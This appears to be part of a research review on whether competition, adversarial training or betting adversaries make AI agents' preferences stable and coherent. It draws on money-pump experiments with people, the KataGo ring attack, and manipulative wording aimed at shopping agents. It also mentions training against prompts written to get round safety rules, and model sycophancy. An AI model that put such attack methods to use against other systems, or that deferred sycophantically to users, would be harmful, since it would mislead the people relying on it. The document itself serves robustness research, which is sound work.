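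Turner expects an agent of the second kind to avoid inputs that would distort its judgement, because it would end up with less of what it values. He gives the example of a man who is kind except in one holiday home, where he becomes abusive. If the man knows this, he can stay away from the house.

Critics reply that an exploit may not look like a mistake to the agent. Suppose an AI values diamonds, but its concept of a diamond also covers a fake that is much easier to make. A good planner would discover the fake and consider it an excellent way to get more diamonds. Defenders of Turner's view answer that the AI learned to pursue real diamonds, so it has no particular reason to look for the fake. The critics think a capable planner will find it anyway.

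The problem critics raise gets worse as an agent searches more options. Suppose a shopping program compares equally good products, misjudges each one's value by up to 50 cents in either direction, with every error equally likely, and picks the one it values most. On average, it overvalues its choice by 17 cents with two products, 41 cents with ten and almost 50 cents with a thousand. With enough products, chance alone produces nearly the largest error that an adversary could cause. Turner accepts that agents cannot avoid this effect entirely, but he expects it to stay small when an agent considers mostly ordinary plans.

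Turner's argument is mainly about plans an agent comes up with on its own, whereas a trading program has to read what other people write. It can avoid a shop it knows is manipulative, as the man avoids the house. With an unfamiliar seller, it has to read the listing to judge whether the wording is manipulative, and by then the wording may already have changed its valuation of the item.

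## Does competition select for stable preferences?

A shopping program that loses money whenever a seller finds the right wording may not stay in use for long. Its owner could switch to another program, its developer could retrain it, or the program could run out of money to trade with. If this happened often enough, competition would favour preferences that stay stable under small changes to the input, even if nobody set out to build them.

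### The argument and what it needs

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that enough pressure to succeed will make an agent look coherent, because the pressure removes the ways of losing that an observer could spot. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes three ways this could happen. An agent may notice that its preferences cost it money and revise them. Its makers, or a process that selects for success, may make it more coherent. Or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

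Grace works through only the first route in detail. Her example is an assistant program that agrees to a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes at $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It now pays $6 and can't attend the classes. Grace argues that the preferences that actually produced these deals are what matter, even though an observer could always suppose that the program wanted exactly this series. If the program wants its user to have a good membership and to keep money, but weighs these goals differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change by its own standards.

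*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (AI Impacts, 2021) lists four conditions for an agent to reform itself: it must detect the problem, face a large enough risk of loss to make it a priority, treat the loss as a reason to change, and be able to alter its own preferences. The paper warns that the pressure to reform may be so weak that it often makes no difference. Flips are probably harder to detect than cycles, because a record of past trades can reveal a cycle but may not include the same offer under two descriptions.

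Developers or competition can select for stable preferences even if the agent notices nothing. This requires that somebody finds the weakness and uses it, that the losses reach whoever shapes the agent, and that protection costs less than the losses. Software sold to consumers may not meet the second condition, because the user pays for a bad purchase while the developer decides how to train the program. For example, if the user never learns that another hotel was cheaper, the developer loses nothing.

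Competition also selects agents on their overall performance. A program that overpays by 1% because flattering descriptions sway it, but saves its users 3% by searching more shops, will beat a perfectly stable program that searches fewer shops.

### A game between attackers and agents

Even if all three conditions hold, competition may leave some exploitable agents. Suppose protection lowers an agent's payoff by c, whether or not anyone attacks it. An attack lowers the attacker's payoff by k and works only on an unprotected agent, which then loses L while the attacker gains g. Attackers can't tell in advance which agents have protection.

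| | Protected agent | Unprotected agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | Agent loses c, attacker loses k | Agent loses L, attacker makes g − k |
| **No attack** | Agent loses c, attacker makes nothing | Neither gains nor loses |

If c is less than L and k is less than g, neither side can settle on a single policy. If every agent had protection, attackers would stop attacking, and agents could then save c by dropping it. Once no agent had it, attackers would attack every time, and agents would adopt it again.

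The two sides are in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing what it does. Attackers are indifferent between attacking and staying away when the unprotected fraction of agents times g equals k, so that fraction is k/g. Agents are indifferent about protection when the attack rate times L equals c, so the attack rate is c/L. With k = 1, g = 10, c = 2 and L = 20, both are 10%. Competition has reduced the number of fragile agents but not to zero, because attackers no longer gain by looking for them once they are rare. If each side adjusts gradually to what the other has been doing, the two rates can circle the equilibrium indefinitely instead of settling at 10%.

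Raising L from 20 to 200 while holding g fixed lowers the attack rate to 1% but still leaves a tenth of agents unprotected, because the unprotected share depends only on the attacker's costs and gains. In a money pump, however, the attacker gains what the agent loses, so g rises with L. If both were 200, only 0.5% of agents would stay unprotected. Cheaper attacks also strengthen selection for protection. If automated testing of wordings cut k to 0.1, with g back at 10, the unprotected share would fall to 1%.

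The result changes if attackers can test an agent before paying for an attack. They then attack only unprotected agents, so every agent is better off paying 2 for protection than losing 20. Sellers may be in this position if they can run a public language model on their own listings as often as they like and know which model their customers use.

If developers bear only part of the losses, selection can fail completely. With the original numbers, a developer who bears less than a tenth of each loss of 20 would save less than 2 by protecting the program, so protection would not be worth paying for even if every program were attacked.

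### Running a money pump on people

Economists have tested whether people become consistent when someone exploits them. They used preference reversals, in which a person chooses one of two gambles but puts a higher price on the other. In one pair, the first gamble offered a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 (otherwise losing $1), and the second offered an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 (otherwise losing $1.50). The two are worth almost the same on average. Many people choose the safer gamble but ask more money for the riskier one, and the opposite pattern is much rarer. Only the form of the question changes, as with the language models that favoured different offers under two kinds of question.

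The review *Preference Reversal* (Braga, 2003) describes the first such test, which Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien ran in 1985. Participants chose between the gambles in each of six pairs and priced all twelve gambles, then repeated both tasks. The experimenters told one group that the experimenters could make any trade that matched a participant's answers, but did not mention a money pump. If someone chose the safer gamble but priced it at $3 and the long shot at $5, for example, the experimenters sold that person the long shot for $5, swapped it for the safer gamble, and bought the safer gamble back for $3. The person lost $2 of real money. The experimenters did this once for each pair on which the person had reversed.

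| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Reversals per person, no arbitrage | 1.89 | 1.68 |
| Reversals per person, arbitrage after each run | 2.42 | 1.60 |
| Average price gap in a reversal, no arbitrage | $4.79 | $3.41 |
| Average price gap in a reversal, arbitrage after each run | $3.27 | $1.77 |

Braga concludes that people became less inconsistent after exploitation. Reversals in the exploited group fell from 2.42 to 1.60, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because that group began with more reversals than the other group and ended with almost the same number. Multiplying reversals by the average gap roughly estimates what an arbitrageur could take from each person. This amount fell by about 64% in the exploited group, from $7.90 to $2.80, and by about 37% in the other group. So exploitation seems to have reduced the losses more than practice alone did, but it didn't make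 people consistent.

Chu and Chu (1990) ran a much harsher test, in which each of 83 people chose between two gambles and named a fair price for each. Nobody played the gambles, so people could lose money only to the money pump. Anyone who chose one gamble but priced the other higher lost money at once and had to answer again about the same pair until their answers were consistent. On the first pair, 29 people reversed their preference in this way, and they lost money an average of 1.7 times before they stopped.

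Only 5 of those 29 reversed on the second pair, as did 11 of the 54 people who had not yet lost anything. By the third pair, 40 people had gone through the pump, and just 1 of them reversed, compared with 6 of the 43 who had not. This is good evidence that the lesson carried over to new pairs, since the 40 had already shown that they were prone to reversals. But Braga points out that their views of the gambles didn't matter, because they had no chance of playing them. They were safe if they gave any two prices in the right order, whatever they thought the gambles were worth.

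The correction also spread to choices that nobody could exploit. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (2007) report in *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* that the learning studied in *Rationality Spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001) reached hypothetical choices, including gambles on experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People mainly changed by putting lower prices on long shots. Cherry and Shogren later found that explaining money pumps with made-up examples, without taking anyone's money, was enough to produce the correction. They also found that people who had gone through a pump, real or hypothetical, priced unlikely prizes lower in other settings too. People may therefore have learned a rule of thumb, such as "don't ask too much for long shots", instead of forming a consistent ranking of gambles. Such a rule would protect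 them from this pump, but there is no reason to expect it to protect them from a seller who rewords a listing.

### What ordinary trading corrects

Overt money pumps are rare outside laboratories. Loomes and colleagues suggest that most people encounter them only as confidence tricks, and avoid them more by ignoring unsolicited offers than by having consistent preferences. Ordinary trading in which nobody runs a money pump is therefore a better test of whether competition selects for stable preferences.

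In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Cox and Grether (1996) had groups of five people sell gambles in auctions repeated five times. When the lowest bidder sold at the second-lowest price and people kept their winnings, reversals fell from about 48% of choices in the first round to 30% in the fifth. The usual pattern, in which people overprice the long shot, also disappeared, and the remaining reversals looked more like random error.

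The auction might have produced this result without making anyone more rational. Bids moved towards earlier market prices, which were usually below what a typical bidder asked because the second-lowest of five bids set the price. This lowered asking prices for the long shots the most, because those varied widely. Loomes and colleagues call this effect shaping. In their experiment that controlled for it, repeated trading still closed much of the gap between what people would pay for a good and what they would accept to sell it, but preference reversals did not fade.

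Their analysis also explains why a market can leave errors uncorrected. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to a bidder who offers $8, and the price depends on other people's bids. If the price is $6, the bidder buys the mug, loses $1 and has a reason to bid less next time. If the price is $4, the bidder still gains $1, and if it is $9, the bidder doesn't buy. The overbid costs money only when the price falls between $5 and $8. Markets therefore mainly correct the errors of traders whose valuations are near the going price. Prices could become sensible while many traders' valuations remained wrong.

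Some inconsistencies survive long experience. Loomes and colleagues cite List's finding that professional sports-card dealers made a type of choice in which a larger set of goods is valued less than a smaller one, and Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec's finding that arbitrary numbers continued to influence people's valuations in repeated markets. People can also become more consistent without losing money to an exploiter. *The Role of Pre-play Learning in Understanding and Eliminating the Preference Reversal* (Kim and Hoffman, 2015) reports that preference reversals disappeared when people watched the gambles played out before choosing and setting prices.

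### When markets protect inconsistent agents

Competition between sellers can also weaken selection by protecting inconsistent buyers. Suppose a woman will receive 3 units of food this month, 2 next month and 1 the month after. Her satisfaction with a month's food is the logarithm of the amount, and she always gives the current month twice the weight of each later one. In month 1, she wants equal amounts of food in months 2 and 3 because she weights them equally. When month 2 arrives, its weight doubles and she wants some of month 3's food back, a change she didn't foresee.

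A monopolist can offer an agent trades that she is only just willing to accept, whereas competing sellers might let her exchange a unit of food in one month for a unit in any other.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any trade | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Monopolist, after the first trade | 2.91 | 1.46 | 1.46 |
| Monopolist, after the second trade | 2.91 | 1.84 | 0.92 |
| Competing sellers, after the first trade | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
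| Competing sellers, after the second trade | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The monopolist leaves her with less food in every month. With competing sellers, she changes her mind just as much but ends up where she began. At market prices, both sides of every trade have the same value. If these prices stay consistent over time, no series of trades can leave her with less of everything.

*Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a general version of this result. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer takes part in a series of trades that strictly reduces what they own, even if they mispredict their own future behaviour. The proof assumes that a person's total satisfaction is the sum of separate amounts from each period. It also applies only where an equilibrium exists. *Non-Existence of Competitive Equilibria with Dynamically Inconsistent Preferences* (Gabrieli and Ghosal, 2009) shows that one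 can fail to exist even in a simple three-period economy of identical consumers whose preferences change over time.

The same reasoning probably limits the two-good pump, although the theorem doesn't cover adversaries who rewrite descriptions. If anyone can trade A plus 20 cents for B, or the reverse, an adversary who makes B look wonderful still can't charge 69 cents for the swap, at least if the agent checks other offers. If the agent buys B and later sells it back, it does both at the same price, but it can still end up with the good it values less.

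With this protection, agents can remain inconsistent indefinitely without going broke. In an earlier version of *Safety in Markets*, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add transaction costs and find that sure losses are then plausible only for people who mispredict their own future behaviour. They conclude that markets filter out inconsistent preferences only if people can make such mistakes. An agent whose choices flip usually can't predict its next choice, because it doesn't know which description it will see. It could therefore lose money in fees by trading back and forth, even if every seller charged the market price.

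Sellers can also exploit people through a market. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) studies people who decide whether to buy a lottery by looking at one earlier buyer and copying that person if it went well. A bet that wins $1 nine times in ten and loses $20 the tenth time would lose $1.10 on average, but nine out of ten earlier buyers would seem to recommend it. The paper shows that trade in a worthless asset can exploit such people over time. Each buyer might have won, so this is not a sure loss from a dominated sequence. The buyers misjudge what the asset is worth, and having many sellers doesn't correct that.

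### Signals and cuckoos

Natural selection has had far longer than any market to remove exploitable responses. In the 1990s, the biologists Anthony Arak and Magnus Enquist used small neural networks to model animals that respond to signals, such as females responding to males' markings. Networks that evolved to respond to one pattern also responded to patterns they had never encountered, sometimes more strongly. Arak and Enquist called these responses hidden preferences. Senders that happened to produce such a pattern gained from it, so their signals evolved to exploit the receivers.

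Selection had not removed the hidden preferences because they did no harm until a sender exploited them. If exploitation then harms the receivers, they can evolve resistance, but a network that changes its response to one pattern may also change its responses to others and gain new weaknesses. The networks were much simpler than any animal's brain. They show how exploitable responses can arise and persist, but not how common such responses are in nature.

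The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, where the cuckoo chick usually throws out the host's own eggs or young. Hosts can avoid this loss by rejecting strange eggs, but they sometimes throw out one of their own by mistake. Suppose rejecting odd-looking eggs saves an average of three chicks in a nest with a cuckoo egg and loses half a chick in a nest without one. Rejection is then worthwhile only if cuckoos use more than one nest in seven. Where cuckoos are rarer, selection favours hosts that accept some cuckoo eggs. As cuckoo eggs come to look more like the host's, hosts make more mistakes and lose more chicks by rejecting eggs.

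This resembles the protection game, because defence becomes less worthwhile as attacks become rarer. In 1998, the biologists Brooke, Davies and Noble reported that reed warblers at an English site rejected fewer foreign eggs as cuckoos there declined. The warblers had probably adjusted their behaviour rather than evolved, which suggests that an animal can sometimes defend itself only when it needs to. However, the cuckoo relies on deception, as the warbler raises the chick because it mistakes the egg for its own. The hidden preferences are closer to flips, although a new signal may also carry information about the sender.

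### Why the pressure may not produce stable preferences

Critics of the selection argument ask who would exploit a highly capable AI system. Many money pumps are contrived, and an opponent who is slower or less informed than the system may never find one. If attacks cost more than they bring in, nobody attacks, and an agent that pays for protection wastes its money.

Inconsistency can also waste resources without any opponent. Grace compares it to two people taking turns driving toward different destinations, or to a company that keeps replacing its chief executive and reversing its plans. An agent that swaps suppliers whenever their brochures change would pay switching costs even if no supplier intended it. But random changes in wording usually shift valuations much less than adversarially chosen ones, so selection against this waste would remove large instabilities and leave small ones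 that only an adversary would find.

An agent that learns to avoid losses in markets does not have to become consistent elsewhere. A trading program might value shares consistently and still choose between restaurants according to the order of a list. The philosopher Adam Bales has argued that even if we expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, we cannot infer that it will act as if maximising expected utility. An agent can avoid some losses with less effort than settling every preference would take, by using thresholds for trading or Thornley's rule against choosing an option worse than one it has already turned down.

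An agent also has a reason not to change its preferences, because it judges the change by the preferences it already has. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A must give up at least one of these preferences to break the cycle, and nothing in the cycle determines which one. AI Impacts notes that such an agent could even infer that losing money was good, since the loss is equivalent to a series of swaps that it considers improvements. A program built to save its owner money seems unlikely to conclude this, but the possibility shows that the pressure to reform often comes from the owner, whose preferences are already more settled, and not from the agent's inconsistency alone.

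Grace accepts that the strength of the pressure is unknown. She points out that humans are still not coherent after hundreds of thousands of years, and that some apparent incoherence, such as hypocrisy, may even have benefited social animals. She also cautions that well-designed machines can change much faster than people evolved. A developer with a record of every failed trade could fix in a week a flaw that natural selection would leave in place, but only if the flaw showed up in the record and was worth fixing.

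### What competition would favour

These conditions lead to different outcomes, and only some of them involve stable preferences.

| Conditions | What competition probably favours |
|---|---|
| Attacks cost more than they earn | Unprotected agents, whose choices still flip |
| Attacks pay, but attackers cannot tell who has protection | A mixture of protected and unprotected agents |
| Attackers can test agents cheaply, and developers bear the losses | Protection for nearly every agent against the attacks in use |
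| Users bear the losses and rarely notice them | Agents that are cheap or useful in other ways, whether or not they are stable |
| Sellers compete openly, and trading costs little | Little change, since inconsistent agents lose little |
| A spending limit or a similar rule prevents most losses | The rule, with unstable valuations behind it |

Competition would favour perturbation-robust preferences in particular only if three conditions held. Attackers would have to keep finding new wordings, orders and images faster than developers could block them one by one. The agent would have to act on material that sellers supply, because otherwise its developer could keep that material out. And a valuation that stays the same under every description would have to cost less over time than a growing collection of specific rules. Sellers who optimise listings for shopping agents could create the first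 two conditions. The third depends on whether developers can train such a valuation at a reasonable cost.

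## What does adversarial training make robust, and where does it stop?

Developers usually rely on adversarial training to make models robust to perturbations. It often works well against the kinds of perturbation used in training, and much less well against others.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make its average loss small. The loss is a number that rises as the model gives less probability to the right answer. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, let an adversary alter each input before the model sees it. The goal then becomes

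min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the model's parameters, x is an input, y is its correct label, L is the loss, and S is the set of perturbations δ that the budget permits. The inner part of the formula gives the highest loss that any permitted perturbation can cause on each input, and E averages that loss over all inputs. Suppose one model has an average loss of 0.1 on unaltered images and 2.0 on the worst permitted versions of them, while another has losses of 0.3 and 0.5. Adversarial training favours the second model because its worst-case loss is lower, although ordinary training would favour the first.

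Mądry and colleagues applied this to small photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8 brightness levels per pixel on a scale from 0 to 255. Suppose the next training image shows a cat. The training program first shifts each pixel at random within the budget. It then calculates whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss, moves every pixel 2 levels in that direction, and pulls back any pixel that is now more than 8 levels from the original. After seven of these steps, it adjusts the network's parameters slightly so that it gives "cat" a higher probability for the altered picture. Because this changes the network, the program repeats the search from scratch the next time the cat image comes up.

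Without adversarial training, the larger of the two networks tested classified 95.2% of ordinary photographs correctly. With it, the network got 87.3% right, and 45.8% under the strongest attack tried. Handwritten digits were much easier, with 98.8% correct on ordinary images and 89.3% under the strongest attack.

If the loss were small for every perturbation in S, no permitted attack could succeed. But the perturbation that the search finds may not be the worst one. To check how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and it ended at a similar loss each time. Much worse perturbations may still exist, but they are probably hard to find with this kind of search.

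### How training differs from competition

Competition and adversarial training both expose a system to attackers and change it where it fails. In a market, attackers stop when attacks are no longer profitable, so some agents can stay unprotected. An adversary in training doesn't need a profit, so it can keep attacking a model that rarely fails. Training can also work where competition does not, because the developer can learn about a weakness without anyone losing money first.

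However, the trainer chooses the adversary, the budget and the penalty for each failure, and can choose badly. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against a quick attack that takes a single large step, the networks learned to handle the narrow range of examples it produced. They had no resistance to an attack that takes several smaller steps, and a real attacker would have had no reason to use only the quick one.

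The training penalty can also differ from the amount of money lost. A booking program may lose 1 cent on one flip and $50 on another, but a standard classification loss does not account for the difference. A developer could weight each error by the money lost, but only if they know what each option is worth to the user.

The objective above averages over inputs, so its adversary chooses only the perturbation, whereas a seller can also choose the input. If training leaves a program with one exploitable offer in 1,000, its average loss may be tiny, but a seller who finds that offer can make it to every customer.

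### Preferences without a right answer

The objective contains a label, y, which must remain correct after the perturbation. Small changes to a photograph leave its label correct, but large enough changes can make any label wrong. Mądry and colleagues point out that an adversary who can change each pixel by more than half its range could turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

Some choices also have labels. If two shops sell identical headphones on identical terms, the cheaper offer is the right one however the offers are worded. But a choice between a quiet hotel and a central one has no label unless the traveller supplies one.

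Without labels, a developer can still require the program to give a hotel the same value under every description of it. But useless programs can meet this requirement perfectly. A program that values every hotel at $100 never changes its valuation, and one that always books the hotel whose name comes first in the alphabet never changes its choice. Training with labels can fail in a similar way. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against a strong adversary, the networks learned to give every image the same label, although ordinary training had made them accurate.

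*TsuGO* (2026) tests language models on problems from Go, a board game in which players capture stones by surrounding them. Each problem is about whether a group of stones can survive. Rotating or reflecting the board leaves the solution essentially the same, and so does swapping the colours along with the player to move. The test scores agreement across these versions separately from accuracy, because a model can be wrong in the same way every time.

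Developers therefore need a second requirement that ties the valuations to something they trust. It could be the user's past choices, or the model's own answer to a neutral description. If that answer is wrong, training the model to repeat it makes the error more stable. A model with cyclic preferences could learn to go round the same cycle under every description, because stability and coherence are independent. (Training against an adversary who places bets aims at coherence instead.)

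Consistency training teaches a model to behave the same way with and without a misleading addition to the prompt, and it sometimes helps with problems it did not target. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes experiments on Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Training the model only on prompts written to get round its safety rules also lowered its score for sycophancy, the tendency to defer to a user's mistaken views, from 1.00 to 0.42. But the training can backfire when two problems call for opposite corrections. A shopping program that learned to ignore whatever sellers add to a listing might also ignore a hotel's honest warning that its lift is broken.

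### The test in Go

The most demanding tests of adversarial training come from programs that play Go. Go has no missing-label problem, since each game has a winner. The best programs are far stronger than people, and an opponent can make only legal moves. In principle, a program can become robust without losing ordinary strength, because perfect play would beat both ordinary and adversarial opponents.

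The Go experiments test whether training can protect a very strong system from an opponent that searches for its weaknesses. This differs slightly from testing for flips, because these opponents change the game itself and not just its presentation. If training fails in such favourable conditions, there is less reason to expect it to completely protect a shopping program that has to read free text.

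In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. The adversary won more than 97% of games, even when KataGo searched enough positions to play at a superhuman level. Training it took less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It wins mainly by leading KataGo to form a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe, then surrounding and capturing the ring. The adversary is otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat.

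Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had begun to start a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from hand-written positions that contain such rings.
- Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of training, each time improving the program against the latest adversary and then training the adversary to beat the improved program. The program played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.
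- They trained a program with a different type of network. KataGo's network builds its picture of the board from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings. They replaced it with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

The table gives the share of games that the adversary won.

| Program | Earlier adversaries | A new adversary trained to beat this program | Positions searched per move in the test of the new adversary |
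|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, without a defence | – | 97% | 4,096 |
| KataGo with hand-written positions | 0% | 65% (December 2023 version), 75% (May 2024 version) | 4,096 |
| Program after nine rounds of training | A few per cent | 59% | 4,096 |
| Program with a transformer | 2.5% | 78% | 65,536 |

All three programs rarely lost to the earlier adversaries, but they lost most of their games to a new one. The defences still made attacks harder to find and often less reliable. Searching more positions also helped. When the May 2024 version of KataGo searched 16 times as many positions, its losses fell from 75% to 56%. Another new adversary beat the nine-round program in 81% of games when the program searched 512 positions per move, but in only 4% when it searched 4,096.

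Nearly all the new adversaries still used rings, but changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it. Those changes hardly matter to a person, who can capture the small group inside the ring before losing the ring. The programs had practised on many rings without learning a rule that covers them all. In a discussion of the forum post *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer classed two differently named attacks as versions of the ring attack, and doubted that the particular variant an adversary finds is significant. One new adversary found a different weakness, getting the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when that version searched 512 positions per move.

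One remaining explanation is how these programs learn. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program trained mainly against itself meets only opponents that share its blind spots, so training gives it little incentive to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They propose training against a varied population of opponents but did not test this.

Two groups have since tried different ways to build a better network. Later in 2024, Ju, Wu and colleagues, in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, combined transformer layers with the older kind and trained the network on a million games between strong human players.

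Ju and colleagues then started games from 24 positions that already contained a ring. The original adversary won 70.44% of games against a network with only the older kind of layer, and 23.91% against the mixed network. They did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, so this result belongs with the table's results for earlier adversaries, against which every defence looked good.

KataGo's contributors were still training it to fix blind spots in 2025, according to its *Extra Networks* page. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that KataGo released transformer networks in 2026 that misread complicated fights less often. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against an adversary trained to beat them. Their greater strength is weak evidence that they would withstand one, since the KataGo that lost 97% of its games to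 an adversary was already superhuman.

### Protection against other kinds of change

In experiments with text, too, protection spreads more easily to similar attacks than to different ones. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) compares two versions of a spam filter, one trained on many attacks and one trained only on messages with extra characters inserted. The second filter did at most 2.3 points worse than the first against five other attacks of the same general kind, 4.0 points worse against an attack that reordered the text, and 19.8 points worse against one that replaced letters with lookalike characters.

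A program that rates product listings is closer to the models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), which give each text a score. Training these models on swapped or altered words consistently made them more resistant to such changes, but it often did little against inserted sentences and sometimes made the models more vulnerable to them. However, reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training, also resisted word swaps well when they were trained on inserted content. Sellers can make either kind of change, so a shopping program trained only on reworded listings could still be vulnerable to an added line about best sellers.

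For chatbots, *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) attributes similar failures to training sets too small to cover the variety of ordinary language. Models remain vulnerable to simple rewordings that are missing from the training data. The paper proposes using another model to generate more varied examples. This may protect against more attacks, but it cannot guarantee that the examples will include an attacker's next attempt.

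Robustness depends on the size of the change as well as its kind. Mądry and colleagues trained their digit network against brightness changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The network resisted attacks up to that size, but its accuracy fell sharply against slightly larger ones.

### What protection costs

Adversarial training lowered the photograph network's accuracy on unaltered images by about 8 percentage points. If attacks always fooled the unprotected network, the protected one would make fewer mistakes overall only when adversaries altered more than about 15% of the images.

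The finished nine-round Go program was weaker in ordinary play than the network it started from, losing 66% of their games when both searched 4,096 positions per move. In the text-scoring experiments, though, adversarial training frequently improved ordinary performance along with robustness.

Adversarial training also takes more computing. With seven rounds of search before each adjustment, a training step takes roughly eight times as much computing as an ordinary one. The nine-round Go program took about 6,600 days on a single graphics processor, beyond what its starting network had taken. In that defence, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as training the program to resist them. The adversary that later beat the program in 81% of games took about 1,400 days, roughly a fifth as much as the defence.

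### Adversaries who adapt

A defence can look stronger than it is if researchers test it only with attacks designed for other systems. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) describes a test of six defences for programs that learn by trial and error, each against the same 432 adversaries, which used one method of attack with different settings. The strongest 5% against one defence overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another, so an adversary that does badly against a new defence may have the wrong settings for it. The Go results show the same problem on a larger scale, since win rates against old adversaries were almost useless for predicting what new ones could do.

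On current evidence, adversarial training makes an agent's choices robust mainly to the changes used in training and to very similar ones. It can offer more when the developer can list every permitted change. For example, two products can appear in only two orders, so a developer can train a shopping program on both and then check that it makes the same choice either way for any given pair. But nobody can list every truthful description of a pair of headphones, and a seller who keeps trying new ones may find one outside the training that changes the program's choice.

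## Does training a model against a betting adversary make it coherent?

A developer could train a model against a betting adversary. The model states probabilities, the adversary looks for bets that guarantee it a profit against them, and the training program adjusts the model to reduce that profit. Two recent arguments attribute incoherence to text prediction itself. If they are right, making models larger or training them on more text would not be enough to fix it, and this kind of training may be needed.

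### Why the likeliest answer can be incoherent

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word. A program then either picks the most likely word or draws one at random according to those probabilities. In *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Goldstein argues that neither method can guarantee coherent answers.

In his example, events A and B cannot both happen. In separate sessions, a user asks the model for the price at which it would either buy or sell a $100 ticket on A, on B, and on "A or B". The model divides its probability among three views of the chances.

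| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| View 1 | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| View 2 | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| View 3 | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The most likely answers are incoherent together, even though each view is coherent. Views 2 and 3 give different answers for A and for B, so view 1's answer is the most likely one for both. Views 2 and 3 give the same answer for "A or B", and their combined weight of 0.6 makes that answer more likely than view 1's. A bookmaker can sell the model the A ticket for $30 and the B ticket for $40, and buy the "A or B" ticket from it for $30. The payouts cancel, so the model loses $40 whatever happens.

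A model's choices can go wrong in the same way. If the model divides its probability among several rankings, its most likely choices can form a cycle, as in the mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues proposed. Drawing answers at random is no better, because the model may choose A over B in one session and B over A in the next.

The argument assumes that the model's word probabilities for related questions are consistent, and that the model is uncertain which probability or choice to state. Goldstein considers three ways a model might still escape.

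The model could answer all the questions in one conversation. After answering 30% and 40%, it could work out that the third answer must be 70%. Goldstein accepts this, but suggests that the coherent agent would exist only within that conversation, and that a new conversation might produce an agent with different preferences. There is some evidence that answering the questions together improves coherence, since GPT-OSS-120B became almost coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 of their questions in one query.

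The model could also have coherent internal probabilities even if its answers are incoherent. Goldstein replies that these would not function as beliefs. A person's beliefs combine with desires to guide action, whereas a model's output depends on which words are likely. This question hardly matters for exploitation, because a bettor trades against the model's answers.

Finally, the model could distort its word probabilities so that its most likely answers are always consistent with each other, or it could be certain which probability to state. Goldstein thinks either would make it worse at predicting text, so training discourages both.

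That last reply seems too quick. The weighted averages in the table are coherent, and Goldstein notes that a person who was uncertain about the chances would state these averages. A developer could compute them from the model's word probabilities without retraining it. The incoherence in his example comes from reporting the most likely answer, and text prediction doesn't make it inevitable. His mechanism also fits GPT-OSS-120B poorly. Averaging that model's repeated answers helped only modestly, so its probabilities for related questions were probably already incoherent.

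Goldstein suggests that people might one day use money pumps to take resources from a hostile AI system, and that short conversations would help keep it exploitable. That plan would fail if the system's developers had already used averaging or a similar repair.

### One question, two authors

In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026), the bettor trades directly at the model's probabilities, so the argument doesn't depend on how the model picks its words.

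Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. The first always asserts that coffee protects the heart and writes formally 80% of the time. The second always denies it and writes informally 80% of the time. Out of 100 texts, 50 are formal, and the first author wrote 40 of those. The best possible predictor therefore gives the claim a probability of 0.80 in a formal context and 0.20 in an informal one.

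A bettor can ask the model informally and buy a $1 ticket on the claim for 20 cents, then ask formally and sell the ticket back for 80 cents. The bettor keeps 60 cents whether or not coffee protects the heart. In general, if each author uses their usual style with probability (1 + ρ)/2, the two prices are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2. The bettor gains ρ on the two tickets, or ρ/2 per unit staked.

The model is coherent within either style, because its probabilities for the claim and its denial add up to 1. Ordinary training scores each prediction separately and never compares the answers to one question asked in two styles. A larger model trained on more of the same text would only get closer to 0.80 and 0.20. If real text resembles this example, training on it would produce the kind of instability that an adversary can exploit by controlling the wording.

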